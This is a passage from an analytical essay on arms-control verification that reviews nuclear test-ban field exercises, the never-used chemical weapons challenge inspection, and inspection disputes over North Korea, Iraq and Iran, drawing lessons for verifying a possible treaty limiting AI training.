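The organisation has instead tested its inspectors in three large field exercises. Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, list the 17 inspection techniques that the treaty permits and how far each exercise tested them. The first exercise, in Kazakhstan in 2008, had serious gaps. Inspectors did not measure radioactive xenon, saw only a demonstration of the argon method, and used borrowed radiation detectors that did not meet the agreed specifications.

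The second exercise ran in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014, after four years of preparation. It involved more than 200 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Inter Press Service's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). The inspectors had 50 portable seismic stations, up from 30 in Kazakhstan, and tried 15 of the 17 techniques at least in part. They still relied on member states for help with several, including the xenon and argon measurements. The exercise did not include drilling, which inspectors would use to reach radioactive rock at the site of an explosion.

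The exercise showed that a team could run many techniques together in the field, but a single rehearsal cannot establish how often inspectors would detect a hidden explosion or accuse an innocent state. Lassina Zerbo, the organisation's head at the time, therefore went too far when he said it had shown that trying to hide a nuclear explosion was "absolutely hopeless". A later comparison of the Kazakhstan and Jordan exercises recommended better logistics and better ways of combining data, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

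The CTBTO first chose Sri Lanka to host the third exercise in 2025 (*Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), but later moved it to Namibia and postponed it to 2026. In 2024, 40 stand-in inspectors took part in a three-week practice exercise in Hungary with nearly 100 tonnes of equipment, according to Scoop (2024).

About 250 people, including external evaluators, took part in the exercise in Namibia, which was scheduled for 10 October to 20 November, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Teams based in the coastal town of Swakopmund searched about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). An outside group of experts wrote the scenario, and the organisers planned interruptions to speed up, disturb or redirect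 the inspectors' work. When they planned the exercise, drilling was still a concept and equipment for measuring argon in the field was still in development. The field work was due to finish only in late November, so a full evaluation will probably take some time.

These exercises make inspection look easier than it would be. The conference abstract *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025) points out that organisers can choose the location in advance, which real inspectors could not do. Some of the equipment for the Namibia exercise travelled by sea, but a real team would have only six days to arrive. The host had also volunteered, so the exercise could not show how inspectors would cope with a government determined to obstruct them.

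### How far the model carries over to AI

A nuclear explosion happens at a particular moment, and stations in many countries record the same pulse. The tester cannot withdraw the signal or change the foreign records. A data center may run for months without producing such a pulse, so analysts have no single moment to look for and no arrival times to compare.

Analysts in the test-ban network also get constant practice. Earthquakes happen every day, and treaty members agree to cooperate on measures that help calibrate the stations and prevent large chemical explosions from being mistaken for nuclear tests. Analysts can therefore check their judgements against many events whose causes they know.

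An AI secretariat would have to create its own practice cases. It could withhold the list of declared data centers from some analysts, ask them to find the sites from satellite images and electricity records, and count how many they missed. It could also measure a false alarm rate by including smelters and paper mills in the search and counting how many the analysts mistook for data centers. The results would probably be too optimistic for hidden sites, whose owners would try to avoid notice, but they would be better than the invented figures of 90% and 5%.

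Confirmation is also easier for a nuclear test, because the explosion is the violation. Inspectors may take nine days to start work. They can still catch some of the xenon after that delay, but a host would have had more than enough time to copy a model elsewhere and erase the logs. Daley warns that a treaty provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model.

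Field exercises would be easier to adapt to AI inspections. Organisers could put AI chips in a few of 20 industrial buildings, fill the rest with cryptocurrency machines or ordinary servers, and send in teams under managed access. The buildings without AI chips would matter as much as those with them, because they would show how often inspectors make false accusations. Repeating the exercise with different hosts and hiding methods would gradually produce error rates for inspectors. There were too few nuclear exercises to provide such rates.

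Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI treaty that borrows much of the test-ban system's structure. Baker observes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and concludes that states could start with incomplete checks on AI and extend them later. Daley thinks two decades is too long to wait for an AI counterpart to the Group of Scientific Experts, and proposes short rounds of testing that could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises before any government has agreed to a treaty.

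## The chemical weapons inspection that no state has requested

The test-ban treaty has not yet taken effect, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed inspectors to visit suspicious sites since it came into force in 1997. Any of its 193 members can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse, yet no member has ever demanded one. These rules are close to what the designers of an AI treaty would want, so it matters why governments have never used them.

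### Asking for an inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention under the supervision of its Executive Council of 41 member governments. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* encourages governments to seek clarification before requesting an inspection. They can question the suspected state directly or through the Council, and the state has 10 days to answer. A government that finds the answer inadequate can ask for more information, then for a special session of the Council.

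A government can also request an inspection without consulting first. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary inspection. The experts noted that members "should" consult first but have no legal duty to do so. Many governments would still take a request without prior consultation as an insult.

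The request must specify the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the suspected violation, and the size and type of the site. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion, but the treaty sets no standard of proof. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until 12 hours before the inspectors land, when the host must have it.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, must vote to stop it. The accuser and the accused cannot vote but still count towards the total, so if both have seats, nine other members can save the inspection by not voting to stop it. Stopping an inspection is much easier under the test-ban treaty, where members must vote to approve the inspection.

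Getting the Council to act on the inspectors' findings would be much harder. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the Council's other decisions on matters of substance need two thirds of all members, or 28 votes. A violator's friends would therefore need 31 votes to stop an inspection, but could stop the Council from declaring a violation if only 14 members withheld their support. Trapp adds that the treaty is vague about who decides whether a state has complied. Some of its negotiators thought each government should judge for itself.

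### From the airport to the gate

The head of the OPCW, called the Director-General, chooses the inspectors, none of whom may come from the accusing or the accused state. The accuser may send an observer. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report will record the refusal. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable:

| Step | Latest time |
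|---|---|
| The host learns the location | 12 hours before the inspectors land |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they land |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after they land |
| Inspectors enter an undeclared site | 108 hours after they land |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours after it starts, unless the host agrees to more |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return to their office |
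| Inspectors submit a final report | 30 days after the inspection |

Much of the delay comes from arguments about the perimeter. The accuser proposes a perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building, and the host can propose a larger one. If they cannot agree within 72 hours of the inspectors' arrival at the site, the host's perimeter applies. Tucker's experts thought a host might want a larger perimeter to keep inspectors further from sensitive buildings or, if it was violating the treaty, to have more places to hide things.

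Hosts can delay inspectors longest at undeclared sites, which the inspectors know least about. A host that uses all the time allowed can keep them out for five days after learning the site's location. At a declared site where the host accepts the perimeter, the inspection begins no more than 27 hours after the inspectors land, according to the timeline in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*.

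The rules also give the host chances to remove evidence. For the first 24 hours after the host learns the location, nobody has to record what leaves the site. For up to 24 hours more, the host may keep the only record, which Tucker says had no credibility with the OPCW. Once the inspectors arrive, they can check lorries, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. During a practice inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left together at a change of shift, and the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and on lorries carrying drums.

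In the invented AI case, removing 8,000 chips would take lorries, because they would be in about 1,000 servers weighing some 130 tonnes. A trained model would be far easier to remove. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about two terabytes, and an employee could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

The 84 hours include nights, so Tucker's experts expected the team to work in shifts around the clock. The OPCW thought its inspectors could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site in that time, and would have to collect them in the first 36 hours to be confident of having results before they left. Some countries also have legal obstacles. In the United States, if the owner refuses entry, an official must obtain a criminal warrant, and a site with three unwilling owners requires three warrants.

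The inspectors report what they found and how well the host state cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

### Protecting secrets while answering the question

Under managed access, the host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing whether a listed substance is present. It can also have inspectors choose a fixed number of rooms at random or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector. To show that what it hides is unrelated to the suspicion, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

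These measures suit a chemical plant, where inspectors can still see the reactor when the computer screens are covered. An AI treaty could not simply copy them, because logging off the computers in a data center would hide the records that inspectors had come to see.

Even at a chemical plant, protecting the host's confidential information can hide much of the answer from inspectors. Software in their portable laboratory conceals part of each result. At the strictest of five settings, it shows only whether one of the most tightly controlled chemicals is present, not which one. The chemist then cannot tell whether the match was exact, or even whether the machine is working properly. The software also ignores chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists, so inspectors would miss a new nerve agent unless the sample went to an outside laboratory. Tucker's experts suggested showing inspectors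 the full results but running every test in front of the host.

Random choice has a similar weakness. In the workshop's scenario, the host let inspectors into 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If one room held the illegal work, inspectors choosing at random had a one in three chance of picking it. Several experts would have let the team walk past all 15 open doors before choosing five. They thought random choice worked best for rows of identical storage bunkers.

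### What the practice inspections showed

By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had held practice challenge inspections, and OPCW staff had taken part in some of them. The British exercises concentrated on protecting military and intelligence secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that no building had proved too sensitive for a well-prepared host to offer some access. This is encouraging for AI developers and their governments, although Walker, as a British official, had reason to present the exercises as a success.

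Behaviour mattered too. British hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious that they were being led. In one exercise, a person playing the accuser's observer arrived with a list of secrets to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to denounce a cover-up. Tucker's experts thought the briefings at American military sites were among the worst, because the hosts tried to say as little as possible. Chemical companies, which had more practice with routine inspections, gave some of the best.

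The exercises also exposed ordinary practical problems. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. The practice teams had only about ten people, but a large site might need many more. The workshop's imaginary inspection required 30 inspectors with six tonnes of equipment, and the only two airlines flying there had ten seats each per flight. At the time, the OPCW did not recruit experts in examining computers, the experts an AI inspectorate would need most.

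Tucker does not report how often inspectors in the practice inspections found a hidden violation or wrongly suspected an innocent host. Like the test-ban exercises, the practice inspections involved only willing hosts.

### Accusations that led to other measures

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025. Nor had any member used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack. No challenge request seems to have followed by the end of November 2026. Governments have had several serious opportunities to make one.

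The earliest case concerned Iran. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Iran had denied it. That January the American official John Bolton called challenge inspections an indispensable tool and suggested that they might be the best way to settle some disputes, but the United States did not request one. It made new accusations against Iran at the OPCW in 2018, again without requesting an inspection.

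Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by the following year, but *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. The Council had already given inspectors special powers in Syria, including access to any site that a member linked to the weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted. Members used these powers and a series of fact-finding missions instead of the normal challenge procedure.

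In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia and was taken to Berlin. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok nerve agent, one of a group that Soviet scientists had developed. Germany asked the OPCW for a *technical assistance visit*, in which OPCW experts help a member at its own request. The experts took their own samples from Navalny, and the results supported the German finding. In October 2021, 45 members sent Russia formal questions under Article IX. Russia denied responsibility and replied with questions of its own.

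Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded that he was killed by epibatidine, a poison found in South American dart frogs. They too requested clarification rather than an inspection. In September 2026 Russia's ambassador said that talks with the OPCW about a visit by its experts were continuing but had many political aspects, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия продолжает диалог с ОЗХО по визиту экспертов, заявил постпред* (2026).

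A dispute over Sudan's alleged chemical weapons was still open in November 2026. The Washington Post had obtained videos, documents and text messages that pointed to a secret stock of chlorine weapons, tests of chlorine bombs and a list of targets. Some OPCW members demanded explanations under Article IX, and the organisation offered Sudan technical assistance, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Sudan had said in July that it was ready to cooperate (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026)). By October, Belgium was complaining that Sudan's replies did not match the gravity of the evidence (Sky News Arabia's *5 دول تصعّد ضد بورتسودان داخل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* (2026)).

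### Why governments didn't ask

One common explanation for the lack of requests is that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state. Suppose an accuser is 80% sure of a violation at a site, and inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding it because the host has had time to prepare. Suppose also that inspectors never accuse the innocent. If they find nothing, the accuser should still be 76% sure. The result is weak evidence of innocence, but other governments may treat it as an acquittal. Tucker's experts wanted accusers to warn everyone beforehand that finding no proof would not establish innocence.

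This explanation fits Iran, where the American accusation concerned a whole weapons programme and an inspection could have cleared only one site. It fits Syria less well, because inspectors were already working there, and even when visits found nothing, the OPCW kept saying that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete.

A related explanation is that a violator can remove the evidence before inspectors get in. Tucker's experts thought a violator would almost certainly refuse to let inspectors into a building that contained filled chemical munitions, because obstruction would harm it less than discovery. They expected inspectors to find a "whiff of cordite" at most. With L at 20 times c, lowering the inspectors' chance of success from 80% to 20% raises the inspection threshold from 6.25% to 25%.

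The Navalny cases fit this explanation best. A poisoner needs only a tiny amount of the substance, and by the time laboratories had identified it, inspectors would have had little to look for. The accusing governments wanted to know who had poisoned Navalny, but a challenge inspection is designed to find out what is happening at a particular place, and they had no obvious building to name.

Governments may also want to protect their intelligence sources. A request does not have to reveal them, but inspectors need precise information to search well, and Tucker's experts expected anything shown to the Council to leak. The risk of exposing sources probably mattered for Iran, since the public version of the American case gave few details. For Sudan, however, much of the evidence came from a newspaper. Tucker's experts had said that published evidence would make a request easier, yet members still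 chose to ask questions instead of requesting an inspection. Protecting sources therefore cannot be the main reason in every case.

States also worry about retaliation, since an accused state can demand an inspection in return. The United States had many military sites it would not want to open, and Cuba had already accused it of breaking the treaty at Guantanamo Bay. Russia could have answered a request over Navalny with one of its own. Sudan could do the same, but the governments questioning it seem to have less to fear from a Sudanese request than from a Russian one.

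Andersson Sundén and colleagues put more weight on great-power protection. Russia alone could not have stopped a challenge inspection in Syria, because that takes 31 votes and no member has a veto. But it could protect Syria afterwards, by helping to gather the 14 Executive Council members needed to prevent a finding and by vetoing action in the UN Security Council. A government that expects an inspection to have no consequences has less reason to request one. The explanation is therefore strong for Syria and even stronger for Russia itself. It doesn't explain Sudan, which had too little support to keep its seat on the Executive Council. Matiashe (2026) reports in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* that in November the members approved a list of African states for the term beginning in May 2027, and Sudan was not on it.

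The explanation that fits the most cases is that governments had easier options. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom at members' request or under decisions of its governing bodies. Trapp writes that the OPCW preferred cooperation from the start. When members failed to pass the necessary laws or submit their declarations, it offered help and avoided calling the failure non-compliance. Trapp thinks this worked well until the attacks in Syria divided the members.

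The easier methods, however, often can't show what an inspection could. Experts in Berlin, without entering Russia, could establish that Navalny had been exposed to a nerve agent, but not where it had been made. An AI treaty would have fewer such substitutes for inspection. A chemical attack leaves evidence in the victims' bodies, sometimes in a country that welcomes inspectors, but a forbidden training run may leave none outside the building and the host's own records. The nearest chemical equivalent is Iran, where the United States suspected a hidden programme but had no attack to investigate, and no easier method settled the matter.

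The lack of requests has also made the first one harder to make. Tucker's experts wanted one or two challenge inspections a year, so that nobody would treat them as extraordinary. By 2002 they already thought that the first was overdue and that the long wait had created an unrealistic expectation that it would expose a clear violation. A state making the first request now, after almost thirty years, would attract even more attention and face greater embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing, so c in the inspection formula has risen with each year that no state made a request.

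### What was still hidden in Syria

Assad's fall in December 2024 gave the OPCW an unusual chance to check its earlier judgements. The new government let inspectors search and helped them, and Koblentz reports that in May 2026 they confirmed the discovery of leftover weapons that Assad's government had never declared.

Less intrusive methods correctly identified problems with Syria's chemical weapons declaration. From 2014 an OPCW team questioned Syrian officials about gaps in the declaration, and samples revealed chemicals that it didn't explain. The OPCW kept the case open for a decade despite Syrian and Russian objections. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

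Interviews, document reviews and visits showed that something was missing but did not locate the weapons. A challenge inspection would have helped only if a member had known which site to name. Syria's special rules already let members name a site, so a lack of legal access was probably not the main obstacle. Inspectors needed better information about where the weapons were and a host that was not hiding them.

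Syria is only one case, and suspicion was unusually high because people were dying in chemical attacks. The OPCW's success in keeping the case open is weak evidence of how well it would detect a hidden stockpile that nobody had used. An AI secretariat could face that harder problem from the start.

### Can an unused right still deter?

Defenders of the procedure can reply that nobody has had to use it because the threat of inspection works. Bolton described challenge inspections as a deterrent as well as a way to establish facts. If every government complied because it feared an inspection, no government would have grounds to request one, and the record would show no requests, as it does now.

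The record would look the same if governments had stopped taking the threat seriously. Suppose the chance that some member would request an inspection had been 10% each year. Twenty-nine years without a request would still occur about one time in twenty, so the true chance could be that high but is probably lower. If five suspected states shared that risk equally, each would face a 2% chance of inspection a year. If inspectors then found half of all violations, the annual chance of detection would be 1%. By the deterrence condition, a 1% chance deters only a state that would lose more than 99 times as much if caught as it would gain if not caught.

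The longer a programme lasts, the more likely it is to be detected. Over ten years the chance of detection would grow to almost 10%, enough to deter a state that would lose about ten times as much from being caught as it would gain from the programme. A chemical stockpile may have to stay hidden for decades, but a training run might take only months, so an unused inspection right would probably deter less under an AI treaty than under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

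In Syria, the right to request a challenge inspection did not deter Assad from keeping or using chemical weapons, but it may still have influenced how many he kept or where he stored them. Records and former officials in Damascus could show whether anyone discussed the risk of an inspection when making those decisions. If officials moved or destroyed weapons because of that risk, that would be direct evidence of deterrence. If nobody mentioned it, that would count against the right's defenders, though the special rules in Syria make it an imperfect test.

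The first real inspection could provide a second test. If other suspected states soon corrected their declarations, fear of inspection would be a likely reason. Counting compliant members cannot show whether that fear keeps states compliant, because most of them probably never wanted chemical weapons.

Tucker's experts thought holding an inspection would restore deterrence even if it found no conclusive evidence, but they warned that requesting one without a real basis could do as much harm as not requesting one. An AI treaty could avoid this dilemma by using automatic rules or a random draw to trigger some inspections from its first year, before it became normal not to use them.

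### Readiness and money in 2026

The OPCW has kept training in case a state requests a challenge inspection. In the year to July 2025, 11 new inspectors qualified for both routine and special missions. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised complex challenge scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia. The organisation has also created an Office of Special Missions to run such work.

Many members have not made the arrangements that inspectors would need. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not designated the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had not provided any information about radio frequencies for the team. Forty-nine had given inspectors visas lasting a year or less, or had provided incomplete or no visa information. The OPCW warns that such gaps could seriously delay an urgent mission. It also loses experienced inspectors because they can normally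 serve only seven years, although members agreed in 2024 to let it rehire them.

Money has since become a more immediate problem. In November 2026 the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid its full contribution (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, announced a pause in operations for December. The work at risk includes destroying the banned munitions in Syria. She also warned that operations could stop from 1 January (Kommersant, 2026, *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*).

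Tucker's experts noticed in 2002 that the budget contained no separate money for challenge inspections, so any such inspection would take funds from routine work. They suggested a reserve fund. An AI treaty would need one from the start, because the members that pay the most may also be the most likely to face an inspection. Under the chemical treaty, a government can ask the Director-General before submitting a request whether the OPCW can act on it immediately. During the December pause, the Director-General might well have to say that it can't.

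## What happened when suspicion did lead to a visit

No government has used the chemical challenge procedure, but suspicion of hidden weapons work has led to inspection demands under other arrangements. Four well-documented cases ended differently: a refusal, a visit that found no evidence of such work and whose result the accuser accepted, hundreds of visits that found no evidence but did not stop a war, and visits that confirmed the suspicion. These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they are well known largely for being part of an international crisis, and any suspicions that a visit settled quietly are missing.

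### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

The case against North Korea began with measurements. North Korea had declared that it separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and IAEA inspectors began checking this in May 1992. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and the waste from a batch should match its plutonium. By July the inspectors had samples that did not match the declared history of the fuel or each other, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, or say whether the additional amount was grams or kilograms.

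The United States then supplied satellite images of two structures that North Korea had not declared. They looked like nuclear waste stores and had been disguised with planted trees and other camouflage, according to an IAEA account published by the United Nations. The measurements had already made inspectors suspicious, and the images showed them where to look for waste that could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had really separated.

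North Korea allowed brief visits to two sites in September 1992. One turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, officials saw only what appeared to be a one-storey military building, but later information indicated that it also had a floor below ground.

The IAEA first asked informally to go back and take samples. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a *special inspection*, its nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection, at this building and a second suspected waste site. It had never before requested one at an undeclared site. According to an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, the IAEA's council of member states, the Board of Governors, looked at the satellite images before backing the request, the first time it had viewed such images.

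North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. The agency replied that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to think it relevant, and its officials later offered to protect any military secrets there. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement that required it to accept inspections. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. Inspectors had still not seen the lower floor nearly nine months after the first inconsistencies.

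The request therefore brought no access and nearly led North Korea to leave the treaty. Doubt grew, and in May 1994 North Korea was unloading fuel rods that could have revealed the reactor's past. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, warned that within days it would be too late to set some aside for measurement. Later that year the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which barred new reactors of the plutonium-producing type and promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors.

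### Kumchang-ri, 1999 and 2000

By 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was breaking this agreement underground at Kumchang-ri. The excavation measured 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a large plutonium-producing reactor, according to *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists. South Korean reports described high-voltage lines and a heavy military guard. In October an opposition lawmaker in Seoul claimed that the site would eventually supply plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

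The United States had to negotiate for access. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that at talks in December 1998, North Korean officials said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to show it. They dropped the demand in March 1999 and agreed to a visit. In return, the United States promised a pilot project to help grow potatoes. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*, the United States also continued to send food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian.

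How much Washington paid for the visit depends on how much food it would have given anyway. NTI values the 600,000 tons of food that followed at about $300 million, the same amount North Korea first requested. But the United States had already donated 500,000 tons in 1998. If it would have given that much again without a visit, the extra food was worth about $50 million.

Fourteen Americans reached the site on 20 May 1999, five months after the December talks. Over three days they crossed the tunnels several times on routes they chose, measuring and filming. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the State Department report reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The US government concluded that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework, was unsuitable for a plutonium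 reactor and poorly designed for separating plutonium. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

Sceptics noted that satellites had shown more vehicles and people at Kumchang-ri before the first visit, and suspected that North Korea had removed equipment. The State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage where anyone would expect nuclear equipment. This is fairly convincing, since a finished plant would be hard to turn back into bare rock. But it also means the visit came too early to rule out later nuclear use. According to the American report, the tunnels could still house a reactor or a plutonium plant if they were substantially modified. The visitors also could not rule out a secret plant somewhere else.

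Even so, the visit reduced doubt about the site enough to help the Clinton administration meet the conditions that Congress had set for funding the Agreed Framework. The administration had called the visit essential to preserving the deal. An American envoy, William Perry, arrived in Pyongyang the day after the team left. But suspicion of North Korea as a whole did not fall. The North Korea Advisory Group (1999) reported to the Speaker of the House of Representatives in October 1999 that the threat from the country had increased since 1994.

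### Iraq, November 2002 to March 2003

Iraq had never fully accounted for its past chemical, biological and missile programmes. UN inspectors had been absent since December 1998, when inspections ended amid accusations of espionage. American and British intelligence agencies believed Iraq still had banned weapons or was rebuilding its programmes. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and the United States threatened war.

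UNMOVIC (2003), the UN commission responsible for chemical, biological and missile inspections, reported that it gave no notice of its visits, that Iraq nearly always admitted its teams promptly, and that it had seen no convincing sign that word of the visits had leaked. But Iraq had already had almost four years without inspectors in which to hide things. Access to people was also slower than access to buildings. Inspectors asked for private interviews with 54 scientists and got 14.

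In 16 weeks UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA 237 at 148, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). Only some of these inspections were at sites named in intelligence tips. Blix, who headed UNMOVIC during the inspections, later put the number of such sites at about three dozen, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*. Britain had supplied leads on 19 sites. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, found that inspectors visited seven of them, partly examined another and searched one more with ground-penetrating radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Blix's Final Words to Security Council on Iraq Are of Caution* (2003) reported American officials' complaints that Blix's team had reached only 10% of the sites the CIA suspected.

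Tips led to a find in only three cases, which Blix listed in a 2004 account on the IAEA website: a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty warheads for chemical weapons. None was a weapon of mass destruction. Blix told the Security Council, in a speech published by the Acronym Institute, that inspectors who followed up claims about mobile biological weapons plants saw food-testing vehicles and containers of seed-processing equipment.

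These results were strong evidence against the tips. Suppose one tip in five had identified a weapons site, and inspectors had a 50% chance of finding the weapons there. They would then have had only about a 2% chance of visiting 36 sites without finding any. This calculation treats the tips as independent, though, and several may have come from the same informants or the same mistaken assumption. It also covers only the sites on the list, so weapons could still have been somewhere else.

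The most substantial disarmament followed from Iraq's own declaration of its Al Samoud 2 missiles. UN experts judged that the missiles could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 of them.

UNMOVIC had more than 250 staff in Iraq by mid-February 2003 and used helicopters and reconnaissance aircraft. It also depended on a threat of invasion, and no AI treaty could make such a threat a normal part of its procedure.

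The clean results did not change the decision for war because the Security Council had required Iraq to show what had happened to its old weapons. Finding no weapons at a site did not account for the missing anthrax. UNMOVIC acknowledged in its final report on the period that neither the inspections nor Iraq's documents had shortened the long list of unresolved issues. Blix told the Security Council that the missing items might not exist, and that Iraq should provide credible evidence if they did not. That was hard to do if Iraq had destroyed both the weapons and the records, as one of its leading weapons scientists said it had.

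The governments that favoured war also trusted their intelligence more than the inspections. Shortly before the invasion, Blix told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that there might not be many banned weapons in Iraq. Blair answered that "our intelligence was clear", according to the Iraq Inquiry. Blix was not certain. He personally still tended to think that Iraq was hiding something, and he wanted months more to finish the work. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the attack began the next day.

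Inspectors in Iraq had found some undeclared activity, but not enough to persuade a majority of the Security Council that force was necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The American-led search after the invasion did not find the suspected weapons of mass destruction, and in 2005 a US commission called the pre-war intelligence "dead wrong", as Sellström recounts in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*.

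### Iran's undeclared locations, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at a rug-cleaning plant in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. From early November the IAEA saw in commercial satellite images that someone was scraping and landscaping the ground there. In 2019 the agency also began asking Iran about three other undeclared locations, Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. Iran was then applying its Additional Protocol, so the agency could seek access without resorting to a special inspection.

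Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019. Access to Varamin and Marivan took longer. The IAEA requested it in January 2020, its Board called on Iran to cooperate in June, and Iran agreed only in late August (Davenport 2020, *Iran, IAEA Reach Agreement*).

Samples from all three places contained man-made uranium particles. The agency believes Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of the site's buildings in 2004, but the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that inspectors still found particles there 16 years later. At Turquzabad, about three months of scraping did not remove several kinds of uranium, including some that contained an isotope formed in reactors.

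Iran removed evidence more successfully at other sites. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that inspectors could not enter a control bunker at Marivan and that Iran later demolished it. Iran had razed Lavisan-Shian and hauled away the rubble before inspectors first saw the site in 2004. The IAEA decided in 2021 that another visit would be worthless.

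Iran denied any undeclared nuclear work. Its atomic energy chief said in 2022 that the traces came from waste brought in from Iraq and other countries, according to SpaceWar. In 2025 Iran blamed sabotage or a malicious act. The change made both explanations harder to believe. Iran made a better point in its comments in the *Explanatory Note* published by Iran Watch, that a few particles don't prove a quantity of nuclear material was ever present. The agency allowed for this at Turquzabad, concluding that the containers there had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both.

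The visits confirmed the suspicion, but much of what inspectors established concerned past activity, and they did not find whatever had left the particles. The agency believes that some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown destination, while Iran says it dismantled them all there. In June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had still given no technically credible explanation, and that the locations had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s (UN News (2025)).

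Iran cooperated less as the investigation went on. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in September 2023 it excluded several experienced inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The timing alone does not show that the Board's finding influenced the attack.

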